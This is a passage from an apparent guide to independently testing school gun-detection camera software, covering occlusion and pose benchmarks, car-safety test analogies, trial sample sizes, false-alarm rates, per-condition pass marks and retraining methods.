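|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 86.8 | 47.8 | 43.7 | 22.1 | 43.4 | 3.7 |
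| Deformable DETR | 89.3 | 61.2 | 36.5 | 15.9 | 48.4 | 11.7 |
| DetectoRS | 87.4 | 60.7 | 48.9 | 25.7 | 54.5 | 10.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, Swin-T | 91.7 | 48.5 | 44.8 | 26.2 | 57.4 | 6.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, ConvNeXt-T | 88.2 | 47.9 | 48.1 | 27.3 | 56.7 | 7.7 |

Every detector did much worse on a dataset it hadn't trained on. The drop was largest on the real crimes in UCF, where the five detectors' average score fell from 52 to 8. The two acted datasets together supplied more than three times as many training images as UCF did, so a shortage of training data can't explain that drop.

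Unfamiliar guns can't be the whole explanation either, because the same detectors' scores for people also fell on UCF, from 86–90 to 16–64, and people don't look very different in a robbery. The low resolution is a more likely cause, which is easy to check by shrinking the acted footage to 320 pixels wide and running the detectors again. If the scores drop sharply there too, the school can solve much of the problem by buying better cameras.

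The scores for familiar sources may also be too high. UCF's frames come from 74 videos, about 22 frames from each, sampled at two frames per second. Frames from the same video may be in both the training and test sets. USRT has only three cameras, so its training and test sets very probably share them.

The researchers tagged test images in which the gun was occluded or blurred, or in which other objects resembled a gun. Only 17 images in USRT and 34 in UCF have the occlusion tag, which is too few for firm conclusions. Swin-T had the best overall score on UCF, 57.4, but came fourth of the five models on the occluded images, with 23.3. The ResNet-50 version of Faster R-CNN had the worst overall score but came second on the occluded images, with 38.9. Yellapragada and colleagues conclude that models which do well overall are also more robust to these difficulties, but their results for occluded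 guns in real crimes don't fit that conclusion very well.

All these detectors are at least three years old, and current products may do much better. The benchmark is more useful as a template for a test that buyers can request, which compares the detector's score on footage from the vendor's usual sources with its score on footage from a site that is new to the detector.

### Does ordinary accuracy predict the rest?

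Footage from new places is expensive, and there is a reasonable case for doing without it. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models of many designs and compared each one's accuracy on an ordinary test with its accuracy on a shifted one. The two were often almost perfectly correlated. For 219 ImageNet models tested on a second set of photographs, collected in the same way as the first, a straight line relating the two accuracies accounted for 99.6% of the variation between models. Changing a network's size, settings or training time mostly moved it along the same line.

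The correlation also appeared in more practical cases. Models that labelled satellite images from 2002 to 2013 kept their ranking on images from 2016 to 2018, even when Miller and colleagues counted only the region of the world where the models were least accurate. Models that identified animals in pictures from automatic wildlife cameras roughly kept their ranking on pictures from cameras not used in training. Networks with higher accuracy on ordinary tests also usually did better on IRUO and ObjectNet. If the best product on the ordinary test is nearly always the best on the hard one, a school could buy that product and spend the money for the hard test on something else.

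As a way of choosing between similar models, this is a good argument, and a tester on a small budget should take it seriously. But a school also has to decide whether even the best product is good enough, and a correlation can't answer that. Miller and colleagues fitted their lines after stretching both axes, so that the relation is

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{new}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{old}}) + b,$$

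where $A_{\text{old}}$ and $A_{\text{new}}$ are the accuracies on the ordinary and the shifted test, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Take two invented sites, both with $a = 1$. One has $b = -0.5$ and the other $b = -1.5$.

| Accuracy on the ordinary test | First site | Second site |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 87% | 56% |
| 98% | 94% | 71% |

The correlation is perfect at both sites, and the same product does better at both, but at the second site it still gets more than a quarter of the images wrong. Finding $b$ requires testing some models on footage from the site. Once several products have been tested there, the line could give a rough prediction for another one.

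That prediction would hold only if the new product falls on the same line. Most of the models in each of Miller's comparisons were trained on the same images, whereas competing vendors train on different ones. On the wildlife pictures, models first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from the others. In the experiments by Madan and colleagues, more varied training moved the two scores in opposite directions. Similarly, in the gun benchmark, Deformable DETR had the lowest score of the five models within USRT, but the highest on both MGD and UCF when trained on other sources.

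Even models trained on the same images can perform equally well in familiar places and very differently in a new one. Miller and colleagues also trained models to find tumours in tissue images from several hospitals and tested them on images from another hospital. Among models that were right 95% of the time on images from the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs didn't remove the spread. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and photographed the tissue, which is worryingly similar to how schools differ in their cameras and lighting.

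The shifted score is an average, so it can hide a weak slice just as the ordinary score can. Medical researchers call this hidden stratification. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a system with high overall accuracy that consistently fails to detect a rare but aggressive kind of cancer. Averages can hide the same problem in software that detects fake news from text. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) reports that one system averaged 88.65% accuracy, but scored 97.37% on military stories and 75.00% on science. Two other systems had almost identical averages, 91.58% and 91.63%, but their accuracy on their worst subjects differed by 2.7 percentage points.

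Accuracy on a slice sometimes follows overall accuracy closely, as it did for the worst region in the satellite test. The same may be true of half-hidden guns, but a tester can find out only by scoring those images separately.

### Crossing occlusion with pose

Occlusion and pose can also combine to cause misses, as distance and angle did in Athena Security's tests. To find these misses, the tester has to test every level of occlusion at every level of pose. The smallest such test has two levels of each, which makes four combinations. The figures here are invented and show the share of pistols that a system recognises.

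| | Grip visible | Hand covers the grip |
|---|---|---|
| Side-on | 96% | 88% |
| End-on | 86% | 52% |

A tester who started from the easy view and changed one thing at a time would see the system find 96%, 88% and 86% of the guns, and might reasonably accept all three results. With both changes together, the system in this example finds only 52%, rather than the 78% that would result if the two losses simply added up.

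This could plausibly happen with a pistol. When a held pistol is seen from the side, the hand hides the grip but leaves the outline of the barrel visible. When a pistol is seen end-on, foreshortening removes that outline, and the grip is the best remaining clue. Either clue may be enough to recognize the pistol, but both are lost when a person points it at the camera.

The extra loss from the combination, called the interaction, is

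$$I = A_{\text{both}} - A_{\text{pose}} - A_{\text{occlusion}} + A_{\text{neither}}.$$

It is zero if the combined loss equals the sum of the separate losses, and negative if the combined loss is larger. In the invented example, it is 52 − 86 − 88 + 96, or −26 points.

Real measurements show a smaller interaction in the same direction. In the enlarged benchmark of ten object types, ResNet-50 scored 83.9% on images with nothing unusual, 76.1% on unusual poses, 58.5% under occlusion and 40.1% with both. If the two losses simply added, the score with both would be 50.7%, so the interaction is −10.6 points. In the 2021 version, Zhao and colleagues found an interaction of −6.6 points between unusual pose and unusual background. But the images that combined two conditions formed separate sets, so they may also have been harder in other ways. A cleaner experiment would paste the same occluder over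 the same share of each object in both usual and unusual poses.

Abbas and Deny's rule for rotated and shrunken objects, which multiplies the two chances of success, needs an adjustment here. Their networks recognised nearly every upright object, while this one started at 83.9%, so the product has to be divided by that figure:

$$\frac{76.1 \times 58.5}{83.9} \approx 53.1.$$

The result is 53.1%, which is 13 points too optimistic. Neither shortcut is safe for occlusion and pose, at least for this network.

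The interaction can also look harmless when a system is already failing. Faster R-CNN's average precision was 40.6 with nothing unusual, 30.4 with an unusual pose, 10.0 with occlusion and 5.4 with both. Subtracting both separate losses from 40.6 predicts a score slightly below zero, so the interaction is positive even though the detector is close to useless when both conditions are present. The four scores matter more than the interaction, and a test report should include them all.

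Three levels of occlusion, three object angles and four distances make 36 combinations, and few schools can film them all. Testers can cover every combination with little effort by using renders and masked photographs, and get an idea of where the classifier does worst. They can then film those combinations at a new site, along with the ones that matter most there. For a camera above an entrance, they should include a half-hidden gun seen end-on, even if the classifier does well on renders of it.

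## Staged trials, sample sizes and pass marks

Footage from new places shows where a system is weak. A school deciding whether to accept the system also needs to know how often it misses guns on the school's own cameras. Counts of detected guns can't provide that rate because they leave out the guns the software failed to report. For example, a ZeroEyes spokesperson told Undark that the company had identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns, and *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions a district whose system identified six real firearms.

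In a staged trial, actors carry replica guns past the installed cameras, so the tester knows how many guns came into view and when. Official car safety tests of this kind are a useful model. They have written rules for speeds, the number of repetitions and what counts as a pass.

### A child behind parked cars

Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates new cars for safety, tests whether a car brakes for a child who comes out from behind parked vehicles. The rating is voluntary (ETSC, *Euro NCAP*, 2026).

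Under Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), a child dummy crosses at 5 km/h in front of a car travelling at 10 to 60 km/h, in steps of 10. A smaller vehicle stands next to the dummy's path, with a larger one behind it. The laboratory times the dummy so that an unbraked car would hit it a quarter, half or three quarters of the way across the car's front. That makes 18 combinations by day and 18 at night.

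The laboratory runs only some of the 36 combinations. Before testing starts, the manufacturer predicts the result for each one on a five-colour scale, from green for no collision to red for no credit, with partial credit for hitting the dummy more slowly. Euro NCAP then draws three combinations at random from the standard set and two from an extended set, once for day and once for night, leaving out any predicted to be red. If all three standard results match the predictions, the car keeps its full predicted score for that set. If two match, it keeps 67%. If only one matches, it keeps 33% if the manufacturer backed its predictions with approved simulations, and nothing otherwise.

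A manufacturer can also pay for two more runs after a failed one, and the car passes if it succeeds in both. This helps unreliable cars. If a car succeeds in a share $p$ of runs and the runs are independent, its chance of passing one test rises from $p$ to

$$p + (1-p)\,p^2.$$

A car that fails one run in five would pass all three standard tests 51% of the time without the extra runs and 80% with them. A gun trial shouldn't copy this rule. Repeating a run is reasonable if an actor took the wrong route, but a missed gun should count in the results.

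Euro NCAP also varies the set-up. The dummy may move 3 km/h faster, start closer, or cross at a slant, and laboratories follow the conditions in Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026). The most relevant variation for occlusion is a change to the layout of the parked vehicles, but the manufacturer normally supplies evidence for this from real driving, and a track test takes place only if Euro NCAP asks for one.

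The obstructed-child test counts for little in the final rating, with day, night and variations together worth 2.5 points. According to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*, all frontal collision tests together make up 60 of the 100 points for crash avoidance. A car could hit the child in every run and still score 97.5 for crash avoidance. A school that adds up results across conditions could likewise miss a complete failure in one of them, which is a good reason to set a separate pass mark for each.

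### The American rule

The US equivalent is a law, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. The government publishes the current text online in the eCFR as *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*. In the obstructed test, a child dummy moves at 5 km/h from behind two parked dummy vehicles while the car approaches at any speed from 10 to 50 km/h. The car must warn the driver and must not touch the dummy.

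| | Euro NCAP | Standard 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary rating | Legal requirement |
| Car's speed | 10 to 60 km/h, in steps of 10 | Any speed from 10 to 50 km/h |
| Point of impact across the car's front | 25%, 50% or 75% | 50% |
| Lighting | Day and night | Day |
| Runs | Five by day and five at night, plus any repeats | No set number |
| Result required | Partial credit for slowing down | No contact |

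If the parked vehicles are as close to the car's path as the rule allows, the child dummy comes into view about 2.2 metres from the middle of that path, roughly 1.6 seconds before the car would reach it. At 50 km/h the car is then 22 metres away. Braking at 0.9 g takes about 11 metres, so the system has about 0.8 seconds to recognise the dummy and apply the brakes.

FLIR's *FMVSS No. 127 Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Test Report* says the standard requires a 100% pass rate. It also says that one of five vehicles passed every test when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tested them in 2023. FLIR makes thermal cameras, so it has an interest in showing that existing systems fall short, but the result it cites comes from the regulator. That result also shows that at least one car on sale at the time could meet a strict standard.

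The rule isn't yet in force. NHTSA issued it in May 2024 and corrected an error in the obstructed test that November (NHTSA, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). Hulshof's *FMVSS 127* (2026) reports that the rule was before a federal appeals court in early 2026, but the deadline had not moved. The text of 6 August 2026 still applies to vehicles made from 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers.

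Both tests measure the performance of the whole vehicle rather than the classifier alone. A car can pass because its radar detected something in the road, even if its camera software misclassified the child. It can also recognise the child correctly and still fail because its brakes are slow. The tests also cover little variation in pose. In the American tests the dummy stands upright, and the car sees it from the side as it crosses or from behind in the other scenarios, so a car that passes could still fail to recognise a child who has fallen over.

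Both programmes also check for unnecessary braking, because a car that braked for everything could otherwise pass the child test. Under the eCFR text, a car must drive over a steel plate, and between two parked vehicles, at 80 km/h without braking sharply. If a car brakes hard in Euro NCAP's tests, Euro NCAP asks its manufacturer for evidence that false alarms are rare on real roads.

### When the camera itself is covered

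Cars also have cameras that watch the driver, and sunglasses or a mask can hide much of the driver's face. Euro NCAP lets manufacturers adjust a car's warnings and braking to the driver's state, for example by warning an attentive driver later. If the monitoring fails, the car must return to its normal setting in less than a second. For cars that use this option, the laboratory runs the crash tests either with a distracted driver or with the monitoring sensor covered.

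Covering the sensor tests how the car behaves when it has no view of the driver at all. Checking whether the software can read a face behind sunglasses takes a separate test with real faces and several kinds of eyewear. The American rule covers a similar failure in the braking system by requiring the car to detect when a blocked sensor has degraded the system's performance and to alert the driver.

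Schools should test this as well, because a camera blocked by a poster or a cobweb won't detect a gun. Without telling the people who watch the system, the tester can partly cover one monitored camera, completely cover another, and record how long someone takes to notice.

### Staging the trial

Before the first trial, the tester should write a plan that fixes the conditions, the number of trials, the pass marks, the rules for discarding a run, the software version and the alarm threshold. Someone outside the project, such as the district's auditor, can keep a dated copy.

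Euro NCAP's system of predictions and random draws would also work well here. The vendor states the miss rate it expects in each condition, and the tester then draws the set-ups at random. If a vendor predicts that its product will miss 5% of guns seen end-on and it misses 40%, the vendor doesn't know the product's limits, which is a reason to doubt its claims about conditions the trial left out.

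The school should put safety before realism by holding the trial when no pupils are in the building, telling the police and the neighbours, and making sure that alerts can't trigger a real response. One person should check that every gun is a replica and have the authority to stop the trial. The replicas should match real guns in size, colour and finish. A bright blue training pistol is safer to handle but may be much easier or harder for the software to recognise than a real gun.

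Actors then follow routes marked with tape, and arrows on the floor show them which way to point the gun. They won't be as precise as a dummy on a motorised platform, whose speed Euro NCAP holds to within 0.2 km/h. A realistic tolerance for the gun's angle is probably about 20 degrees, as in ObjectNet. Someone who can't see the software's output should check each recording and discard runs outside the tolerance, because a person who has seen the alerts can too easily find reasons to discard the runs that went badly.

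That person should also record whether the gun was visible, from which side, and how much of it was hidden. If the gun never came into view, the run is a coverage failure and should be recorded in a separate column.

About half of the runs should use harmless objects, with the same actors making the same gestures, so that the human reviewers can't assume every image shows a gun. The tester records the reviewers' decision on each run, along with any alert and its delay.

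### Who runs it, and what outside evidence exists

The vendor shouldn't run the trial or write the report. For example, IPVM, a publication that covers security equipment, reports in *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* that Evolv, which makes walk-through scanners for school entrances, paid a testing centre at the University of Southern Mississippi to evaluate its scanner, and that neither side disclosed the payment. According to IPVM, which based its report on more than 1,000 pages of documents, the centre let Evolv set the evaluation criteria, heavily edit the final report and conceal test failures. The ACLU notes that IPVM had found the scanner better than ordinary metal detectors at ignoring keys and phones, but a buyer who read only the centre's report couldn't have told which results to trust.

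A payment from the vendor need not compromise a test if the report discloses it and the vendor controls neither the criteria nor the text. Vendor staff can also help during the test, since they may notice that a camera has the wrong settings. Euro NCAP lets manufacturers check the set-up and request changes, but only the laboratory can make them. If the laboratory suspects interference, it warns the manufacturer's representative, who must leave the site after a second incident.

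There is little independent evidence on camera gun detection. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University who has studied the technology's limits, told Undark that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but nobody knows yet how successful they are in the real world.

Vendors may offer an official designation instead. ZeroEyes announced that it had earned full designation under the SAFETY Act, a US law that limits liability after terrorist attacks. The company says it had to show the Department of Homeland Security several years of testing, and that its customers are protected from certain lawsuits until mid-2029. ZeroEyes' *What Should You Expect From Our Gun Detection Technology?* describes the designation as validating how a vendor builds its software, handles its data and deploys the product.

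The liability designation has some value, because careless vendors probably fail such a review. But a school can't use it to work out how often the system misses half-hidden guns. It makes sense to ask ZeroEyes for the test results it gave the department, separated by how much of the gun was hidden and which way it pointed.

Regulators can also act when a vendor promises too much. In 2024 Evolv settled a Federal Trade Commission case that accused it of deceptive advertising. Undark reports that the settlement barred the company from making unsupported claims and required it to let schools cancel their contracts. This remedy comes after the purchase, and in Utica it came after a stabbing. Buyers should check what their own state's laws and grant conditions require, but even without a legal requirement they can make occlusion and pose results a condition of the contract, along with the right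 to cancel if the trial fails.

### How many trials?

Suppose the software catches every gun in $n$ independent trials. If its true miss rate were $p$, the chance of such a clean result would be $(1-p)^n$. To have 95% confidence that the miss rate is below $p$, the tester needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

This formula gives 299 trials for a miss rate of 1%, 59 for 5%, 29 for 10% and 14 for 20%. By the same formula, three clean passes, as in one of Euro NCAP's standard sets, rule out only failure rates above 63%. Euro NCAP can use so few trials because it is checking a manufacturer's predictions, and the manufacturer doesn't know which ones it will check. A school has no comparable data on the product.

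A test that allows no misses will often fail good software. A system with a true miss rate of 1% would get through 59 trials without a miss only 55% of the time. A test with more trials can allow a few misses and still give the same 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below 5%.

| Trials | Misses allowed | Chance that a system with a 1% miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
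| 124 | 2 | 87% |
| 153 | 3 | 93% |
| 181 | 4 | 96% |

The number of trials grows quickly when each slice needs its own result. Twenty slices at 59 trials each make 1,180 trials, or 59 hours of work at three minutes a trial. Testing more slices also raises the risk of rejecting good software. Even with 181 trials per slice, a system with a 1% miss rate on every slice would pass all twenty less than half the time. If there isn't time to test twenty slices properly, it is better to choose the five or six that matter.

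With many slices, some may also pass by luck. If the miss rate were exactly 5% in all twenty, there would be a 63% chance that at least one got through 59 trials without a miss. This does no harm if the school accepts the system only when every slice passes, because one lucky slice isn't enough. But if the school plans to use the software only where it passed, it would need 117 trials without a miss in each slice to keep the chance of any lucky pass below 5%.

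One trial can count towards several slices if the slices overlap. Three object angles, three levels of occlusion and four distances make ten slices. A balanced set of 236 trials gives each distance 59 trials and each angle and occlusion level about 78. But each of the 36 combinations of angle, occlusion and distance gets only six or seven trials, and seven trials without a miss only rule out miss rates above 35%. If a half-hidden gun seen end-on is the main worry, that combination needs 59 trials of its own.

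All of this assumes that the trials are independent, and staged trials seldom are. If one actor with one replica walks the same route ten times, the tenth walk adds little to the first. A common correction divides the number of trials by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of trials from each pair of actor and replica, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. With 60 trials, ten from each of six pairs, and a correlation of 0.5, the test is about as informative as 11 independent trials. Eleven trials without a miss rule out only miss rates above 24%. Thirty people doing two walks each is therefore much better than six people doing ten each.

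### One event, many frames

A camera records many frames of the same gun, and the software needs to recognise it in only one or a few of them. Vendors sometimes argue from this that a modest detection rate per frame is good enough. If the software has a 50% chance in each frame, and the frames are independent, the chance of at least one detection in ten frames is

$$1 - 0.5^{10} = 99.9\%.$$

But if the person holds the gun in the same position throughout, the ten frames are nearly the same picture, and the software may recognise the gun in all of them or in none. The table shows three ways an average of 50% per frame can turn out over ten frames.

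| What happens within an event | Events caught |
|---|---|
| Every frame is independent | 99.9% |
| Half the events have a 90% chance per frame, the other half 10% | 83% |
| Every frame gives the same result | 50% |

Recording more frames per second doesn't solve this, because neighbouring frames become even more alike. Movement does help, since a turning wrist may show the camera a better view. How much it helps depends on how people move at the site, so the tester should count each walk past the camera as one trial, however many frames it produces. The number of detections per walk is still useful, because if most walks have either none or a great many, the failures come from the pose or the covering and will last as long as the person holds still.

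Some systems wait for several detections before they raise an alert, to filter out brief errors. If the chance of detecting an object is 50% in each of ten independent frames, requiring three detections instead of one lowers the chance of an alert from 99.9% to 94.5%. The filter stops fewer false alarms than it would if frames were independent, because a crisp packet held in the same way can look like a gun in frame after frame.

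### False alarms over a school day

One hundred cameras that each send one frame a second for eight hours produce

$$100 \times 1 \times 8 \times 3{,}600 = 2{,}880{,}000 \text{ frames}.$$

At one false alarm per million frames, the school would get about three a day. Even software that was right about 99.99% of empty frames would raise 288 a day. The percentage of correct frames is therefore nearly useless for judging false alarms, and a buyer should ask for the number of false alarms per camera per day.

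Three false alarms a day add up to more than 500 over a 180-day school year. If a gun comes into view once in ten years, the reviewers will see more than 5,000 false alarms for every real one. If they wrongly report one in 500 of those false alarms as real, the school can expect about one needless emergency a year.

The scale is far larger for a vendor with its own monitoring centre. ZeroEyes' *Human-Verified Threat Detection* (2026) reports more than 7 trillion frames for the first ten months of 2026. At one false alarm per million frames, its reviewers would see around 23,000 false alarms a day. The company's actual rate may be much lower, but it would have to be about one in 230 million to produce only 100 a day.

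Staged runs with umbrellas and phones show which objects cause false alarms, but not how often false alarms happen in ordinary use. To measure that, the software has to run on the live cameras for several weeks, with its alerts going only to a log. Several alerts on the same object within a minute should count as one. If false alarms come at random at an average of one a week, the chance of none in three weeks is $e^{-3}$, or about 5%. Three weeks without one therefore gives 95% confidence that the average is below one a week. The trial should include band practice, a sports day and a rehearsal for the school play, because a quiet period won't represent the rest of the year.

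### A pass mark for each slice

In the earlier invented example of 1,000 gun incidents, the software missed 13% of guns overall. It would pass a test that allowed it to miss 15%, even though it missed most guns seen end-on near an entrance.

One way to set separate marks is to decide how much harm from misses the school will tolerate in any one condition. Let that limit be $B$, let $N_k$ be the number of incidents in condition $k$, and let $h_k$ be the harm that an alert would avert in each. The highest acceptable miss rate is then

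$$m_k^{\max} = \frac{B}{N_k\,h_k}.$$

With a limit of 40 units of harm per 1,000 incidents, the example gives these pass marks, rounded to the nearest 5%.

| Condition | Incidents × harm | Highest acceptable miss rate | Trials needed with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-on in a corridor | 750 | 5% | 59 |
| More than half hidden | 200 | 20% | 14 |
| End-on at an entrance | 200 | 20% | 14 |
| Upside down | 10 | No limit | 0 |

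The software in the example missed 4% of guns in the first condition, 30% in the second and 80% in the third, so it meets the first pass mark and fails the next two. The whole test needs 87 trials, far fewer than 1,180. A school that wants to avoid rejecting good software should run more trials and allow some misses. The limit of 40 units is a judgement, like the harm weights.

The human baseline helps to interpret a failure. If people who study the same recordings miss 30% of the end-on guns, software is unlikely to miss fewer than 20%, and the school should move the camera or add another one rather than raise the limit to 35% so that the product passes. A school might still buy software that fails one slice if it does well on the others and staff can cover the gap, for example by watching the entrance in person. But the contract and the staff training should state that the software doesn't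 protect the entrance.

The alarm threshold affects both the pass marks for misses and the limit on false alarms. Lowering it allows less certain detections to trigger an alarm, so the system catches more half-hidden guns but also mistakes more umbrellas for guns. The figures below are invented and assume a school with 100 cameras.

| Threshold | Side-on guns missed | Half-hidden guns missed | False alarms per day |
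|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1% | 12% | 29 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 25% | 3 |
| 0.7 | 8% | 48% | 0.3 |

Suppose the school lets the software miss up to 5% of side-on guns and 20% of half-hidden ones, and raise up to five false alarms a day. At a setting of 0.3, the software stays within both limits for misses but raises far too many false alarms. At 0.5 it misses too many half-hidden guns, and at 0.7 it misses too many of both kinds. A setting between 0.3 and 0.5 might just meet all three limits, so the school could test some. If none does, it has to find a better product or pay for more reviewers. Going from 0.5 to 0.3 would catch 13 more of every 100 half-hidden guns and add about 4,700 false alarms a year.

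A vendor could truthfully quote the 1% from the first row and the 0.3 false alarms a day from the last, but no school could get both at once, because they come from different settings. The tester should use the same setting for the staged guns and for the weeks of live running. The contract should name that setting, because the results no longer apply if someone changes it afterwards.

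## Improving a classifier that fails, and testing it again

Software that misses the pass mark may be fixable. The vendor can change the training images or the network's design, or add a step that alters each picture before classification. A school usually can't do any of this, but it can decide who looks at doubtful images and where the cameras go. Some of these changes lower accuracy on images that the old version classified correctly, so the retest has to cover more than the slices it failed on.

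### More varied training images

The simplest way to improve a classifier that fails on partly hidden objects is to cover parts of the training images and keep the labels. If the grip is missing from some of the pictures labelled "handgun", the network has to learn other signs of a handgun as well. Engineers can use photographs they already have, and the finished classifier runs no slower.

*Improving Classification of Occluded Objects through Scene Context* (King, Leeds and colleagues, 2025) compared training sets for a YOLOv3 detector that had to recognise ten grocery items, often partly hidden. The detector got 51.1% right after training on clear pictures only, 70.3% after training on occluded pictures only, and 79.2% after training on both. The training sets probably differed in size, so some of the gain from using both may come from having more pictures.

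Covering parts of the training images seems to help less when most of the object is hidden. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) describes a model that estimates an object's orientation, trained on images partly covered by random patches. It was the best of the models compared when 20–40% of the object was hidden and close to the best at 40–60%, but fell behind at 60–80%. Some of the other models used larger images or had trained on similar data, which may explain part of the gap.

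For unusual poses, engineers can add rendered views. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, compared several ways of choosing them. They collected 1,000 3D models, ten for each of 100 ImageNet classes, and held out one per class for testing. Their own method, viewpoint-adversarial training, alternates between two steps. A search program finds the views of each training object that the classifier handles worst, and then the training program adjusts the classifier's weights using renders of those views mixed with ordinary photographs. In symbols, the aim is

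$$\min_W \sum_i \max_{p_i}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p_i}\big[\text{loss}(W,v)\big]+\lambda H(p_i)\Big),$$

where $W$ stands for the classifier's weights and $p_i$ is a distribution over views $v$ of object $i$. The term $H$ measures how spread out that distribution is, and $\lambda$ sets how much the spread counts. Without it, the search could settle on a single bad angle, and the classifier would learn that angle and little else.

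| Training images | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, worst views | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, worst views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 85.6% | 9.0% | 92.9% | 29.1% |
| Plus renders of usual views | 85.8% | 19.3% | 92.8% | 46.5% |
| Plus renders of random views | 85.8% | 33.5% | 92.8% | 67.3% |
| Plus renders of the worst views | 85.7% | 59.6% | 92.6% | 83.1% |

The gains were large, and accuracy on photographs hardly changed. The gains also held for 3D models outside the training set, unlike in the earlier attempt by Alcorn and colleagues, who had only one 3D model per class.

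But the gains shrink quickly as the test images become less like the training renders. ResNet-50 gained 50.6 points on the worst views of the held-out models, 10.8 on an older set of difficult renders, and 1.5 on ObjectNet's photographs. Other factors may explain some of this drop, since the worst views had the most room for improvement and ObjectNet's photographs are also hard because of their backgrounds, which this training doesn't address. Even so, a vendor's classifier that gained 50 points on renders may have gained only a point or two at the school.

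Retraining can require fairly few resources. *Omniview-Tuning* (2024) adapted three versions of CLIP to unusual viewpoints, training a number of parameters equal to 3 to 4% of each model's total. Accuracy rose by 16.6 to 22.4 points on ImageNet-V+, a set of nearly 100,000 difficult renders made by Ruan's team, and by 1.3 to 2.1 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Fine-tuning on a few clear pictures of the right classes can also help with partly hidden objects, as it did in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*.

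### Networks built from parts

Before large transformers became common, some researchers tried to build resistance to occlusion into the network itself. The best-known result is CompositionalNets, by Kortylewski and colleagues. An ordinary convolutional network turns the image into a grid of features, and a statistical model of each class replaces the usual final layers. This model gives the probability of finding each feature at each position, such as a wheel at the lower left of a car.

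*Robust Object Detection under Occlusion with Context-Aware CompositionalNets* (2020) explains how this model deals with hidden parts. At every position, either the model of the object or a model of occluders accounts for the feature. Leaving out some weighting terms, the score for class $y$ is

$$S_y=\sum_p \max\big(\log P(f_p\mid \text{object } y),\ \log P(f_p\mid \text{occluder})\big),$$

where $f_p$ is the feature at position $p$. Suppose a sleeve covers the place where a pistol's grip should be. The pistol model might give that feature a probability of one in a million, enough to cancel out several good matches elsewhere. If the occluder model gives it one in a hundred, the sleeve does much less damage to the score for "pistol".

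CompositionalNets are now mainly of historical interest. In the original tests on vehicles, they beat related approaches under both artificial and real occlusion, although only 73 of the real images had 60 to 80% of the vehicle hidden. Kassaw and colleagues chose the design for IRUO because it had outperformed other networks built for occlusion, but on IRUO it did worse than ordinary networks. The context-aware version did worse still on the groceries. King and colleagues report a recall of 8.9%, about what guessing among ten items would give, and attribute it to the crowded scenes. The low score could also mean that the network needed more adapting to the new images than it got.

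### Turning the object back to a familiar view

A different approach leaves the classifier alone and changes the picture. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* describes a method called FoCAL that looks for a more familiar view of the object before classifying it. For an object rotated in depth, it works as follows:

1. A generative model builds a 3D model of the object from the single picture, making up the sides that the camera didn't record.
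2. The program renders this 3D model from 60 directions.
3. Two other models rate how typical each render looks. CLIP rates how well it matches known categories, and Stable Diffusion, an image generator, rates how much it resembles ordinary pictures.
4. The program gives the most typical render to the classifier, which labels it as usual.

If $x$ is the picture, $t(x)$ a changed version of it and $E$ the combined rating, with low values for typical pictures, the program chooses

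$$t^*=\arg\min_t E(t(x))$$

and the classifier labels $t^*(x)$. No part of this requires retraining.

On rendered objects, accuracy on the hardest of 36 views rose from 12% to 62%. The researchers had first discarded about two thirds of the objects, mostly to remove confusing labels, so the test was easier than the full collection. The search for the best view also wasn't responsible for the whole gain. Averaging the classifier's answers over ten randomly chosen renders gave 63.7% on the hardest views, so much of the benefit came from having a 3D model at all. (Averaging over the ten most typical renders gave 71.3%.)

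The results on real video also need careful interpretation. The test used only frames in which the classifier gave the correct label a probability below 30%. FoCAL raised accuracy on these frames from 5.7% to 49.5%, but rotating them by a random angle also raised it, to 38.8%. When a test contains only images that a classifier often misclassifies, almost any change to them will raise accuracy.

Searching for a familiar view can also make a classifier get wrong a picture it would otherwise have got right. In another experiment, the program only had to undo rotations in the plane of the picture, in steps of 45 degrees. ResNet-50's accuracy on randomly rotated ImageNet photographs rose from 49.0% to 62.4%, but its accuracy on upright ones fell from 73.3% to 64.4%, so the method raises overall accuracy only if at least 40% of the pictures are randomly rotated. For CLIP, which lost only 1.9 points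 on upright pictures, the threshold is about 22%.

Speed is a bigger obstacle for live video. The 3D version took 13.3 seconds per picture on a professional graphics card, while the whole Antioch shooting lasted 17 seconds. The researchers suggest skipping the search when a picture already looks normal. In a first experiment, they could tell upright from rotated photographs 95% of the time.

A gun detector carries another risk, which the researchers did not test. A pistol seen end-on shows very little of its shape, so the generative model has to fill in most of it and might produce a torch instead. It could also turn a crisp packet into a convincing pistol. A reviewer should therefore always get the original image.

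### Masking whatever covers the object

OASIC, by Gijzen and colleagues, applies the same idea to occlusion. It builds on their finding that vegetation and rubble reduce accuracy more than flat grey over the same part of the picture. If the texture of the covering does harm of its own, painting it grey should help even though no more of the object becomes visible. The method has four steps:

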